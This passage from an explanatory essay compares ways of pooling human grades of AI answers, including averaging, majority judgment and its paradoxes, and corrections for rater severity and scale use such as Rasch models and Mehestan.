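If the pooled preferences also treat Ann and Ben alike, P and Q have the same pooled value, so R has that value too. The rule then ranks giving both people 2 and giving one 4 and the other nothing equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin between P and Q seems fairer than always choosing P, because the coin gives Ben a chance. Collective rationality rules out this preference, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. Someone who shares Diamond's view would reject that premise. Amartya Sen objected instead that the numbers in the theorem describe choices between gambles, and that it takes a further argument to show they measure how well off people are.

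The first premise, which defines the numbers that the theorem adds, is the problem for grades. Rater 1 gave A a 4, B a 3 and C a 2. For these to be utilities in Harsanyi's sense, rater 1 would have to be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Developers don't usually ask raters to make such comparisons, and a rater may choose a 3 just because the guide describes a 3 as "mostly helpful".

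The theorem also doesn't show that raters should count equally. If one person's utilities are doubled and their weight is halved, the weighted sum stays the same, so equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are already measured in the same unit. A scale from 0 to 4 limits all raters to the same range, even if one cares far more than another about the answer. Macé observes that score voting has the same formula as the utilitarian sum but restricts the numbers to a fixed range, whereas utilities can take any value.

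### The numbers behind the labels

Suppose the five raters chose words from "poor" to "excellent", and the developer then converted the words to numbers. The table shows the averages under three conversions, all of which keep the words in order.

| Numbers for the five labels | A (frank) | B (cautious) | C (vague) | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | B, A, C |
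| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | A, B, C |
| 0, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | B, C, A |

With every rater's grades unchanged, A comes first if "excellent" is worth 10 and last if "poor" is set far below the other labels. If only the value of "excellent" changes, the winner changes when it is worth 5, where A and B tie. A beats B when the step up to "excellent" is worth more than two of the lower steps.

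Scales of 0 to 4 and 1 to 5 always agree, because only the relative sizes of the steps matter.

B stays above C in every row because B's grades *dominate* C's. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, sort each option's grades from highest to lowest and say that one option dominates another if its grade is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. If higher grades always get higher numbers, no choice of numbers can reverse the order of such a pair. A developer can therefore check which results depend on the choice of numbers. In the example, these are A against B and A against C.

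Balinski and Laraki argue that averages are meaningless unless each step on the scale has the same significance wherever it occurs. In diving and figure skating, they say, going from 9 to 9.5 is much harder than going from 4.5 to 5. They contrast this with Danish schools, which number their six grades 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0. The Danes spaced the numbers unevenly so that one point would mean the same amount anywhere on the scale.

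There is also an argument for spacing the grades equally. Macé considers a condition called *compensation*, under which an answer's standing stays the same if one rater raises it by one grade and another lowers it by one grade. Summing equally spaced grades is the only rule that meets both this condition and the stronger form of unanimity, where one strict preference is enough.

Macé derives the same rule from another condition, which matters more when raters differ in strictness. If one rater raises two answers by one grade each, their pooled order must not change. The condition fails if "excellent" is worth 10. A rater who gives two answers the third and fourth labels puts them 1 point apart, but a slightly more generous rater who gives them the fourth and fifth puts them 7 points apart. The generous rater then has seven times as much influence on which answer comes first, for no good reason.

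Equal spacing is reasonable if raters differ mainly in how strict they are and the developer doesn't want strictness to affect the result. It is also reasonable if the guide defines the steps by equal amounts of something, such as the share of a user's questions that the answer deals with correctly, or if raters know that the numbers will be averaged and choose them accordingly. Amounts of money, such as what a rater would pay for a better answer, already have a unit. Equal spacing is hard to defend if the lowest label covers both useless and dangerous answers, because the drop from 1 to 0 could be trivial or enormous. The least-squares fit that Wang and colleagues used treats every step as equal, whether or not their raters did.

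### Can two raters outvote three?

Three of the five raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher average grade because the other two prefer B three times as strongly.

Critics regard this as a defect. Most people think that the option with more supporters should win when there are only two, and social choice theorists commonly demand that a rule for many options agree with majority rule on each pair whenever it can. Balinski and Laraki cite a theorem by Kenneth May as a main reason for this view. May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule based on comparisons that always gives a result, treats all voters equally and both options equally, and makes a tied or leading option win if a voter shifts toward it. The theorem assumes that voters report only which option they prefer. May admitted in a footnote that "the realism of this condition may be questioned".

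Defenders of score voting say that its whole purpose is to take account of strong feelings. The Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* argues that overriding a 51 percent majority "may even be desirable". The idea predates the modern campaign for score voting. Balinski and Laraki quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked whether majority rule still makes sense if the minority cares much more passionately. Similarly, Laslier (2018) writes in *The strange “Majority Judgment”* that majority rule doesn't seem advisable if 49 percent of voters strongly prefer one option and 51 percent slightly prefer the other.

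Aouad and colleagues describe a case for language models in which the majority and the average disagree. Suppose 70 percent of users gain 1 unit of utility from a certain answer and the other 30 percent lose 10. Users lose 2.3 units on average, but a reward model fitted to comparisons in the usual way still ranks the answer above the alternative, however large the minority's loss. Aouad and colleagues also show that the majority and the average agree about every pair of answers if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The two can disagree when opinion is lopsided, as when many people like something a little and a few hate it.

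Majority rule can also discard information that nearly everybody would want to use. Balinski and Laraki examined 737 ballots from a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, in which voters graded the candidates. François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. But the same grades could have come from an electorate in which about 60 percent graded Sarkozy above Hollande, mostly by a single step, and 26 percent graded Hollande higher, mostly by a lot. Majority rule would then have elected Sarkozy despite his worse grades. Averaging always ranks a candidate whose grades dominate another's higher.

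Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, tried to measure how badly majority rule and points rules violate each other's principles. When majority rule picks the option with fewer points, the violation is the other option's lead in points as a share of its total. When a points rule picks the option that fewer voters prefer, the violation is the majority's lead in voters as a share of the majority. Using points based on places in rankings, they found that majority rule's violations were smaller on average than the Borda count's. If we apply the same measures to the five raters' grades, the violation is 3/15, or 20 percent, for choosing A and 1/3, or 33 percent, for choosing B, so majority rule again looks better. But if the scale runs from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 4, the totals become 2 for A and 5 for B, and the violation for choosing A rises to 60 percent. The measure can't settle the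 matter for grades because it depends on where the scale puts its zero.

The defenders' argument seems right in principle, but it needs grades that measure strength of feeling. Changing the numbers attached to the labels can easily change whether the other two raters care enough to outweigh the three who prefer A, even though it never changes that those three prefer A. A developer who lets B win is assuming that the step from "good" to "excellent" is worth less than two of the steps below it, and that the two zeros express real objections rather than exaggeration.

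### How much can one grade do?

With *n* raters and a scale from 0 to 4, changing one grade can move the average by at most 4/*n*. That is 0.8 points with five raters and 0.008 points with five hundred.

If rater 1 lowers the grade for A, the frank answer, from 4 to 0, A's average falls from 2.4 to 1.6, and A drops from second place to last, below C, the vague answer. In a panel of 500 with the same mix of opinions, 300 raters give A a 4 and 200 give it a 0. One such change lowers A's average only to 2.392, and 51 raters would have to make the same change to put A below C.

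A large panel doesn't protect against a large group, though. Those 51 raters are about 10 percent of the panel, and 10 percent of a panel of 50,000 could have much the same effect. Employing 1,000 raters doesn't help either if only three grade each answer, because a single grade can then move the average by 1.33 points.

The fixed scale limits how far one rater can move the average. If raters could report any number, one of them could write a million and decide the result alone. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, makes the absence of such "minority overrides" one of the conditions that characterize score voting.

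The length of the scale also determines how small a minority can overrule everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater who gives one answer a 4 and another a 0 counts four times as much as a rater who separates them by one point. Just over a fifth of the raters can therefore outweigh the rest, if the rest prefer the other answer by only one point. On a scale from 0 to 100, about 1 percent can. If raters can only approve or disapprove, all preferences between two answers have the same strength, so the average agrees with the majority of those who graded the two differently.

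## What does taking the median grade guarantee, and what does it break?

Ranking answers by their median grade is less predictable than score voting, which adds up points, but the developer no longer has to decide how many points each label is worth. The best-known median rule, Balinski and Laraki's majority judgment, has several good properties as long as the same raters grade every answer. But the result can change for strange reasons when raters join, and even a fixed panel can choose an answer that nearly all its members like less than another.

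### How majority judgment works

An answer's pooled grade is the middle one when its grades are listed from highest to lowest. Balinski and Laraki call this the *majority grade*. At least half of the raters gave the answer that grade or higher, and at least half gave it that grade or lower.

With an even number of raters there are two middle grades, and majority judgment takes the lower. The statistician Francis Galton, who recommended the median for group decisions in 1907, would have taken the mean of the two. Taking a mean requires numbers with meaningful gaps between them, and there may be no label halfway between "good" and "excellent". Balinski and Laraki justify the lower grade with a condition they call rewarding consensus. Suppose two raters give one answer a 4 and a 1, and another answer a 3 and a 2. Both of the second answer's grades lie between those of the first, so the condition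 ranks the second answer higher. Taking the lower middle grade gives this result, because the second answer gets a 2 and the first gets a 1. Taking the higher middle grade would put the first answer ahead, 4 to 3, and taking the mean would tie them at 2.5.

With only about five labels, many answers share a majority grade. To break a tie, the rule removes one majority grade from each answer's list, finds the majority grades of what is left, and repeats this until they differ. Balinski and Laraki give a real example from 2015, in which a jury of six at a Paris university graded students applying for doctoral fellowships and two students tied on "very good".

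| | First student | Second student | Majority grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six grades | excellent, very good (4), good | excellent (2), very good (2), good, passable | very good, very good |
| One "very good" removed from each | excellent, very good (3), good | excellent (2), very good, good, passable | very good, very good |
| Another removed from each | excellent, very good (2), good | excellent (2), good, passable | very good, good |

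The first student wins at the third step, although three jurors graded the second student higher, two graded the first higher, and one gave both the same grade.

Removing grades this way is equivalent to comparing the two lists position by position, starting near the middle and working outwards. With five raters, the rule first compares the third-highest grades, then the fourth-highest, the second-highest, the lowest and finally the highest. Two answers therefore tie only if they have the same set of grades.

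### Other ways to break a tie

In a large electorate, a quicker method almost always gives the same result. For each of the two tied candidates, it calculates the share of voters who graded the candidate above the shared median and the share who graded the candidate below it. If the largest of these four shares is above the median, that candidate wins, and if it is below, that candidate loses.

In the French poll of 2012, François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had a median of "good". Hollande won because, of the four shares of voters who graded either candidate above or below "good", the largest was the 45.05 percent who graded him above it. But 43.28 percent graded him below "good". If one percent of the voters had moved him from above "good" to below it, the share below would have been the largest, at 44.28 percent, and he would have lost to Bayrou.

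Fabre's *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* examines rules that use both the share of grades above a candidate's median and the share below it. The *typical judgment* subtracts the share below from the share above. The *usual judgment* divides this difference by the share at the median. The *central judgment* uses the relative size of the two shares. Andrew Jennings suggested the usual judgment in 2010, and it is also called graduated majority judgment.

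| | Above "good" | At "good" | Below "good" | Typical judgment | Usual judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hollande in the poll | 45.05 | 11.67 | 43.28 | +1.77 | +0.15 |
| Hollande after the change | 44.05 | 11.67 | 44.28 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Bayrou | 34.06 | 25.24 | 40.71 | −6.65 | −0.26 |

Under both rules, Hollande's score falls slightly but stays well ahead of Bayrou's. The usual judgment is also continuous, meaning that small changes in the shares never make a candidate's score jump. Balinski and Laraki prefer their own method because it is the only one that agrees with majority rule when voters are polarized.

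### What holds for a fixed panel

The median alone satisfies independence and monotonicity. Majority judgment, which adds tie-breaking to the median, also satisfies both because it compares the same positions in every answer's list of grades. If one answer's grades dominate another's, the first difference between their lists must therefore favour the dominant answer.

The numbers attached to the labels don't matter either. Majority judgment puts the novelist's answers in the order A, B, C under all three numberings that gave different orders under averaging.

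The result does depend on where the labels divide the scale. Suppose the developer merges the top two labels. The frank answer, A, then has three grades at the top and two at the bottom, while the cautious answer, B, has five at the top. The medians tie, the fourth-highest grades break the tie, and B wins. Balinski and Laraki prove that every rule that meets their basic conditions, including averaging, can change its result in this way. This change can't happen when one answer's grades dominate the other's.

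Monotonicity is also a weaker guarantee here than under averaging, where raising any grade raises the average. Laslier notes that changing one grade usually leaves the median unchanged. A's majority grade is 4 whether raters 4 and 5 hate the answer or love it.

### Why a fixed position, and why the middle one?

Balinski and Laraki use the term *order function* for any rule that reports the grade in a fixed position, such as the highest, the second lowest or the middle one. They prove that these are the only rules with certain properties, the most important of which concerns labels.

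Suppose a rule pools grades of 0, 1 and 4 into a 2. We could renumber the scale so that 0, 1 and 4 stay the same but the old 2 becomes a 3. The raters' numbers haven't changed, so the rule still returns a 2, which now stands for a different level of quality. To avoid this, a rule has to return one of the raters' grades. If the result also must not jump when grades change slightly, the rule has to take the grade at the same position every time, with the grades sorted from lowest to highest.

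Balinski and Laraki also think the pooled grade should stay the same when a rater moves closer to it, because the panel is then more united behind that grade. Averaging doesn't meet this condition. A's average is 2.4, and if rater 1 lowers A from 4 to 3, which is closer to 2.4, the average drops to 2.2. Again, only order functions meet the condition. Order functions also limit what a rater can gain by giving a false grade.

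Unlike these arguments, Galton's favours the middle position over the lowest or the highest. If the panel settled on any grade other than the median, a majority would consider it too high or a majority would consider it too low. The median also minimizes the total distance between the pooled grade and the raters' own grades. Giving A the median, 4, leaves raters 4 and 5 each 4 points away, for a total of 8. Giving it the average, 2.4, leaves three raters 1.6 points away and two raters 2.4 points away, for a total of 9.6. The average has the smaller total only if we square the distances first, which gives large disagreements extra weight.

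The median's advantages apply to finding the right grade for a single answer. Laslier's main criticism is that Balinski and Laraki wrongly extend these advantages to comparing two medians.

### A hundred voters against one

Laslier gives an example with 101 voters who mark two candidates out of 20.

| Number of voters | Mark for candidate A | Mark for candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
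| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A hundred voters prefer A and one prefers B, but B wins because its median grade is 10 and A's is 9. The average grades are about 14.4 for A and 5.5 for B.

Each of the hundred raters in the majority prefers A by 9 points, and the lone dissenter prefers B by only 1, so strength of feeling can't justify overruling the majority.

B wins because 51 of the 101 voters gave it at least 10, while only 50 gave A that much. The first 50 voters gave both candidates at least 10 and the next 50 gave both less than 10, so the difference between the two counts comes entirely from the last voter. In general, a voter who grades both candidates above the cutoff, or both below it, doesn't help either against the other, however large the gap between the two grades.

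Laslier also reports a less artificial example by Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting. It is loosely based on the 2000 US presidential election.

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 percent | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 percent | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 percent | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Nader wins, although 97 percent of voters prefer Gore to Nader. The result depends on Gore's supporters thinking slightly better of Nader than Nader's supporters think of Gore. Laslier describes this as a spoiler effect. It is odd that Nader finishes above Gore, but independence still holds, because Gore is ahead of Bush whether or not Nader stands.

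### Two late diners

In another of Laslier's examples, eleven friends use majority judgment to choose between two restaurants. Two are late, so the other nine start without them. The labels, from best to worst, are "excellent", "very good", "good", "quite good", "acceptable", "mediocre" and "to be rejected".

| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First nine diners | excellent, very good (2), quite good (3), acceptable (3) | very good (2), good (2), acceptable (2), mediocre, to be rejected (2) |
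| Median of nine | quite good | acceptable |
| All eleven diners | excellent (3), very good (2), quite good (3), acceptable (3) | very good (4), good (2), acceptable (2), mediocre, to be rejected (2) |
| Median of eleven | quite good | good |

Majority judgment picks A from the grades of the first nine raters. Two more raters then grade A excellent and B very good, and majority judgment switches to B. The two would have done better not to submit grades, so majority judgment fails the participation criterion. Voting theorists call this the *no-show paradox*.

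Two new grades near the top of each list move the middle position up by one place. In A's list, the next grade up is another "quite good", so the median stays the same. In B's list, the next grade up is "good", so the median jumps from "acceptable" past "quite good" to "good". The result depends on the grade just above each old median, which the latecomers don't influence. The tie-breaking rules don't help, because the medians aren't tied.

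The same example shows that consistency fails. The nine choose A, and the two latecomers alone would also choose A, but all eleven together choose B. If a developer buys grades from two contractors and the same answer wins in each set, a different answer may win when the sets are combined.

Latecomers with no preference could also have decided where the group went, because giving both restaurants the same grade can change which median is higher. The group would have gone to B if the latecomers had graded both restaurants excellent, and to A if they had graded both acceptable.

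A single new rater can cause the same problem in the novelist example. A is ahead of B by 4 to 3 on the median. Suppose a sixth rater gives A a 2 and B a 0. A's grades are now 4, 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, so its majority grade, the lower of the two middle grades, is 2. B's majority grade is still 3, so B wins. Of the ten pairs of grades a sixth rater could give that put A above B, three make B win.

### The half that is easiest to please

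Laslier explains these results with a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a policy by how it treats the person who does worst under it. Ranking answers by their lowest grade would apply this principle to the whole panel, whereas majority judgment applies it only to the smallest majority of raters who like each answer best. The lowest grade in that group is the median, so the answer with the highest median gives some majority of raters the highest possible minimum grade, whatever grades the other raters give.

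In the novelist example, that half is raters 1 to 3, who all give A a 4. Raters 4 and 5 give A very low grades, but its median would be 4 whatever grades they gave.

Laslier also imagines voters spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, who judge each policy by its distance from their own position. The left half has 49 percent of the voters and the right half has 51 percent, spread evenly within each half. In a majority vote, a policy at about 0.51 beats every other. The policy with the best median is at about 0.75, in the middle of the right half. Because voters are slightly closer together on the right, half of all voters are within 0.245 of this policy, compared with 0.250 for a policy at the centre. The gain is tiny, and with only a few grade labels the two policies might well have the same median. Still, a small difference in size between the two sides can move the result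 from the centre of the whole population to the centre of one side.

Laslier's account of the method is arithmetically correct, because it follows from the definition of a median, although Balinski called it "very strange" in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*. Laslier's word "neglect" for the other half is more debatable, because every rater's grades help determine the median and the favoured half can consist of different people for each answer. But if one group of raters regularly has different tastes from the rest, the same people may be left out repeatedly.

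### The defenders' replies

One reply to critics who judge the median by majority rule is that majority rule is itself unreliable between two candidates. Balinski and Laraki call it a *domination paradox* when the majority prefers the candidate with the dominated grades, as in the possible contest between Hollande and Sarkozy. *Electoral reform* (Laraki, 2022) gives a simple example.

| Share of voters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
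| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | excellent | acceptable |
| 30 percent | excellent | inadequate |
| 36 percent | acceptable | excellent |
| 24 percent | inadequate | acceptable |

Sixty percent of voters grade B higher than A. But A has more "excellent" grades than B, 40 percent to 36, and fewer "inadequate" ones, 24 percent to 30. A wins under both majority judgment and averaging.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a rule must always follow the majority between two options, but it doesn't justify the result in Laslier's example with 101 voters. When each option's marks are sorted from highest to lowest, A is ahead in 100 of the 101 positions. The concern for good grades that justifies overruling the majority in Laraki's example therefore supports the majority's choice here. Score voting also avoids the domination paradox, so the paradox is no reason to prefer the median to the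 average.

Laraki also argues that critics make two incompatible demands, that a rule avoid the no-show paradox and that it always elect a candidate who would beat each of the others in a majority vote. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule can meet both when there are enough candidates and voters. But majority judgment meets neither, while score voting avoids the paradox when every rater grades every answer. Balinski and Laraki accept that, among rules for grades that meet their basic conditions, only those that add up points avoid the paradox. They reject such rules because adding points requires every step between grades to mean the same amount and because voters can easily exaggerate.

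Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, call the no-show paradox "as a practical matter impossible" and prove that it can't occur with only three grades. Laraki considers it less likely than a tie in an ordinary election. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) still counts it among the most serious flaws a voting rule can have, because it might discourage people from voting.

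For a single voter in a large election, the reply is convincing, because one ballot can move a median only if the middle of the list falls almost exactly on the border between two labels. Most pairs of candidates also appear to be safe from a reversal, because one candidate's grades dominate the other's. A's grades dominate B's if, for every label, at least as many raters give A that label or better as give it to B. A new rater who grades A above B then can't put B ahead, and neither can merging two groups if A's grades dominate in both. One candidate's grades dominated the other's in 34 of the 45 pairs in the 2012 French poll, in 50 of 66 pairs in a 2007 experiment in the French town of Orsay, and in 13 of 15 pairs for the fellowship jury.

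However, the median and the average agree on those pairs. A developer's choice between the median and the average matters only when neither answer's grades dominate the other's, and in those cases the median can fail participation and consistency.

The remaining reply, from Galton, is that the group can defend a median grade. If somebody asks why the panel graded an answer "good", the chair can say that a majority would have voted down any higher grade and a majority would have voted down any lower one. The chair couldn't defend an average of 2.4 this way. Galton's argument is strong when the pooled grade is the result, as when a wine jury awards medals or a developer wants to know whether raters find an answer acceptable. It is much weaker when the developer wants to know which of two answers is better, because a majority can support each of the two grades and still disagree with the order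 they produce. In Laslier's example, all but one of the 101 voters disagree with that order.

### Why the size of the panel matters

Most of these failures matter more for rating panels than for elections. Laslier's example with 101 voters needs two blocs of exactly equal size, but there is also a version with three voters. Only the order of the marks matters, so the example also works on a scale from 0 to 4.

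| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Second answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

Two of the three raters prefer the first answer, but the second wins. These grades are not unusual, and a developer who collects three grades for each of thousands of answers should expect others like them.

Participation also matters for a different reason when raters are paid. They will turn up anyway, so the worry about discouraging voters hardly applies. But extra grades are supposed to make the developer's result more reliable, and when a sixth rater who prefers A can cause A to lose, buying more grades may move the result away from what the new raters think.

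Small panels also produce more ties, so the tie-breaking rule decides more of the results. Balinski and Laraki tested majority judgment at a wine competition in 2006, with juries of up to five and a scale of five labels. The judges used just three of the labels for 97 percent of their grades. With three raters, majority judgment breaks a tie by comparing the lowest grades before the highest, so one harsh rater can easily settle it.

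A larger panel makes it harder for one rater to change the result, but the median still doesn't reflect how low a minority's grades are. If 300 of 500 raters give A a 4 and 200 give it a 0, its median is 4, just as it is when three of five raters give it a 4 and two give it a 0.

Taking the lower middle grade on even panels can change the ranking when some grades are missing. With two raters, the lower middle grade is the lower grade, so either rater alone can give an answer a low majority grade. With four, two low grades are enough. If rater 1 had never seen A, A's grades would be 4, 4, 0 and 0, and its majority grade would be 0. A would fall from first place to last, below the vague answer C. Under averaging, A would drop from 2.4 to 2.0, level with C. A developer who uses majority judgment should therefore have the same odd number of raters grade every answer.

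## Can one rater's 4 be compared with another's?

The average and the median treat one rater's 4 as equal to another's, but measurements show that people use grading scales very differently. A developer can rescale the grades, keep only each rater's ranking, or ask raters for amounts of money instead of grades, but none of these works in every case.

### How differently people use a scale

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings. Each panel of five judged 50 paintings from one category (flower-and-bird, landscape or figure). The specialists first graded every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared half of all possible pairs of those paintings on the same five qualities.

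The specialists read a description of every grade and could look at example paintings for the different grades while they worked. Even so, their average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 10 percent of the time, and another did so 81 percent of the time. The three panels graded different paintings, which may explain some of this spread. But each category held a similar mix of good, medium and poor paintings, so the paintings probably don't explain all of it.

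Raters' scales can differ in position and in width. Suppose a rater thinks three answers deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3. A *lenient* rater with the same opinions might give them 2, 3 and 4, and a *harsh* rater 0, 1 and 2. An *extreme* rater exaggerates the differences and gives 0, 2 and 4. A *narrow* rater shrinks the differences and, on a scale of whole numbers, may give all three a 2.

Leniency and harshness distort the averages only when raters grade different answers, but the range of grades a rater uses matters even when everyone grades the same ones. The extreme rater puts 4 points between the best and worst answers and the lenient rater puts 2, so the extreme rater has twice as much influence on how the answers are ranked.

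Comparisons avoid much of this, and the specialists did agree more when they compared paintings than when they graded them. On a measure where 1 means that all five members of a panel ranked the paintings identically, comparisons scored 0.795 and grades 0.697. But the specialists still differed in how often they called ties, with some never calling one and one specialist doing so in about a quarter of cases.

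Comparisons also took 108 of the roughly 115 hours that the specialists worked. The ranking from three specialists' grades correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from the full panel's grades. The ranking from one specialist's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons, and those comparisons took about five times as long as the three specialists' grading. The test favours the grades, because three people are a larger share of a five-person panel than one person is. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might learn more from extra grades than from comparisons.

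### Telling a harsh rater from a poor answer

A rater with a low average may be harsh, or may have graded poor answers. Researchers who study exams and other graded assessments often separate the two with the *many-facet Rasch model*, which dates from 1989. It gives each rater a number for *severity* and estimates this together with the quality of each answer:

log (chance of a grade ÷ chance of the grade below it) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of that step on the scale

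If two raters grade some of the same answers and one usually gives lower grades, the model assigns that rater a higher severity. It then adjusts for this when scoring answers that only the severe rater graded. The full formula also has a term for the criterion being graded, such as helpfulness or accuracy.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used this model to compare people with nine AI raters, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human grades came from a collection of social media comments that more than 11,000 people had graded on ten questions about hatefulness. On 70 comments with more than 200 human grades each, all nine AI raters were less severe than the median person, which here means they called comments hateful more readily. If a developer replaced some of the people with AI models, the comments the models graded would therefore tend to look more hateful.

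AI raters may also use a narrower range of the scale. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and AI models graded how harmful stereotypes were, and the models used the top of the scale less than people did. The models also agreed with each other more than people did. The standard deviation of the grades for a single stereotype averaged 0.61 among models and 1.00 among people.

But agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol's AI raters agreed closely on a question about violence, but the estimated difficulties of the scale's steps were out of order, so a higher step could be easier to reach than a lower one. The collection's creators had already merged that question's grades into two because people also had trouble with the full scale.

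The Rasch model is a limited remedy. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume that a rater is equally severe towards everything they grade and that the order of grading makes no difference. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether severity depended on which group a comment attacked, and found that it did in 82 of 126 combinations of AI rater and group. All nine AI raters were readier than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful. A single correction for each rater would not remove these differences.

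Correcting for harshness can also go wrong when a rater disagrees with others about only one kind of answer. In the novelist example, raters 1 and 4 gave the same grades to every answer except the frank one, but rater 4's average is 1.33 points lower. A model with only one severity number for each rater would treat rater 4 as harsh in general and raise the scores of other answers that only rater 4 had graded, even though rater 4 was harsh only about frankness.

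### Rescaling each rater separately

A simpler remedy adjusts each rater's grades without looking at anyone else's. *Min-max normalization* stretches them to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled grade = (grade − rater's lowest grade) ÷ (rater's highest grade − rater's lowest grade)

The lenient, harsh and extreme raters' grades for the three answers all become 0, 0.5 and 1. *Standardization* subtracts the average of a rater's grades from each grade and divides by their standard deviation, so these three raters all end up with −1, 0 and 1. Neither formula helps with the narrow rater, whose three 2s no longer show any difference between the answers.

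Both formulas work well here because the raters graded the same answers. If they hadn't, min-max normalization would still give a 1 to the best answer each rater saw, however bad it was.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows how serious this problem is, starting from a very modest requirement called *sparse unanimity*. Suppose all raters hold the same opinions and their scales differ only in position and width. Each rater grades only some of the answers, but for any two raters there are two answers that both have graded, and each rater gave the two different grades. If each answer has enough raters, the pooled scores should match the shared opinions, apart from a shift or stretch of the whole scale.

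Allouah and colleagues proved that no reasonable rule can meet this requirement if it rescales each rater separately and then pools the grades one answer at a time. This applies to both formulas above, whether the developer then takes the average or the median.

In a case like the one their proof uses, a hundred answers have true qualities from 1 to 100, and every rater grades answer 1, answer 2 and one other.

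| Answers graded | Grades | After min-max normalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.50, 1 |
| 1, 2 and 50 | 1, 2, 50 | 0, 0.02, 1 |
| 1, 2 and 100 | 1, 2, 100 | 0, 0.01, 1 |

Every answer from the third to the hundredth gets a score of 1, because each is the best that its raters saw. Adding raters doesn't help, since they would produce the same 1s. Standardization does only slightly better, giving answer 3 a score of 1.00 and answer 100 a score of 1.15. The raw grades in this case were already comparable, and rescaling made them less so.

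A developer can avoid this case by choosing which answers raters see. If every rater graded answer 1, answer 100 and one other, min-max normalization would recover all the qualities exactly. So it helps to give every rater the same very poor answer and the same very good one.

Without such planning, rescaling can do more harm than good. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, who ran the selection of papers for a machine learning conference in 2012. He tried normalizing the reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

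### Scaling raters against each other

Allouah and colleagues' method, Mehestan, uses the answers that raters have in common. The researchers illustrate the problem with four answers whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters grade the first three answers, taking one point off each true score. The other half grade the last three, doubling each true score and adding two points.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
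| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's grades | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Second group's grades | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group after step 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Second group after step 1 | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| First group after step 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | |
| Second group after step 3 | | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Mehestan has four steps:

1. It applies min-max normalization to each rater. If we stopped here and took averages, the gaps between neighbouring answers would be in the ratio 1 to 4 to 1, when they should be 1 to 2 to 1.
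2. It compares the widths of the raters' scales. For each pair of raters, it finds the pairs of answers that both graded and divides one rater's gap by the other's. Both groups now have a gap of 0.67 between answers 2 and 3, so nobody's scale needs stretching.
3. It compares the positions of the scales. On the shared answers, the second group's scores are 0.33 below the first group's. Each rater moves by the average of their differences from all the raters, including themselves, so the first group moves down by 0.17 and the second moves up by 0.17.
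4. It takes a kind of median of the adjusted scores for each answer. The two groups now agree on answers 2 and 3, and the gaps are in the correct ratio.

Step 2 matters more in the case with a hundred answers. The rater who saw answers 1, 2 and 3 left a gap of 0.5 between answers 1 and 2, while the rater who saw answers 1, 2 and 100 left a gap of about 0.01 between them. Multiplying the second rater's scores by the ratio of those gaps, 49.5, gives answer 100 a score of 49.5, compared with 1 for answer 3. These proportions are right because answer 100 is 99 steps above answer 1, and answer 3 is 2 steps above it.

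This precision depends on raters recording tiny differences accurately. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater who had seen answer 100 would probably give both answer 1 and answer 2 a 0, leaving no gap to compare. Any error in a small gap also becomes a large error in the ratio.

Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan satisfies sparse unanimity, but the number of raters in their guarantee is large. Each answer needs about

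(8 ÷ L) × (largest gap between true scores ÷ smallest gap)²

raters, where L is the most that any one rater can change a score. With the four answers above and L set to 0.1, as in some of their experiments, this comes to 1,280 raters for each answer.

The method can work with far fewer. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 answers, Mehestan recovered the shared opinions well once raters had graded enough of the answers, while taking the median after min-max normalization did not. But when raters graded very few answers, Mehestan did worse than min-max normalization, because many raters had graded no answers in common. Data sets like NVIDIA's, with three or four raters for each answer, may well have this problem unless the developer repeatedly assigns the same raters to the same answers.

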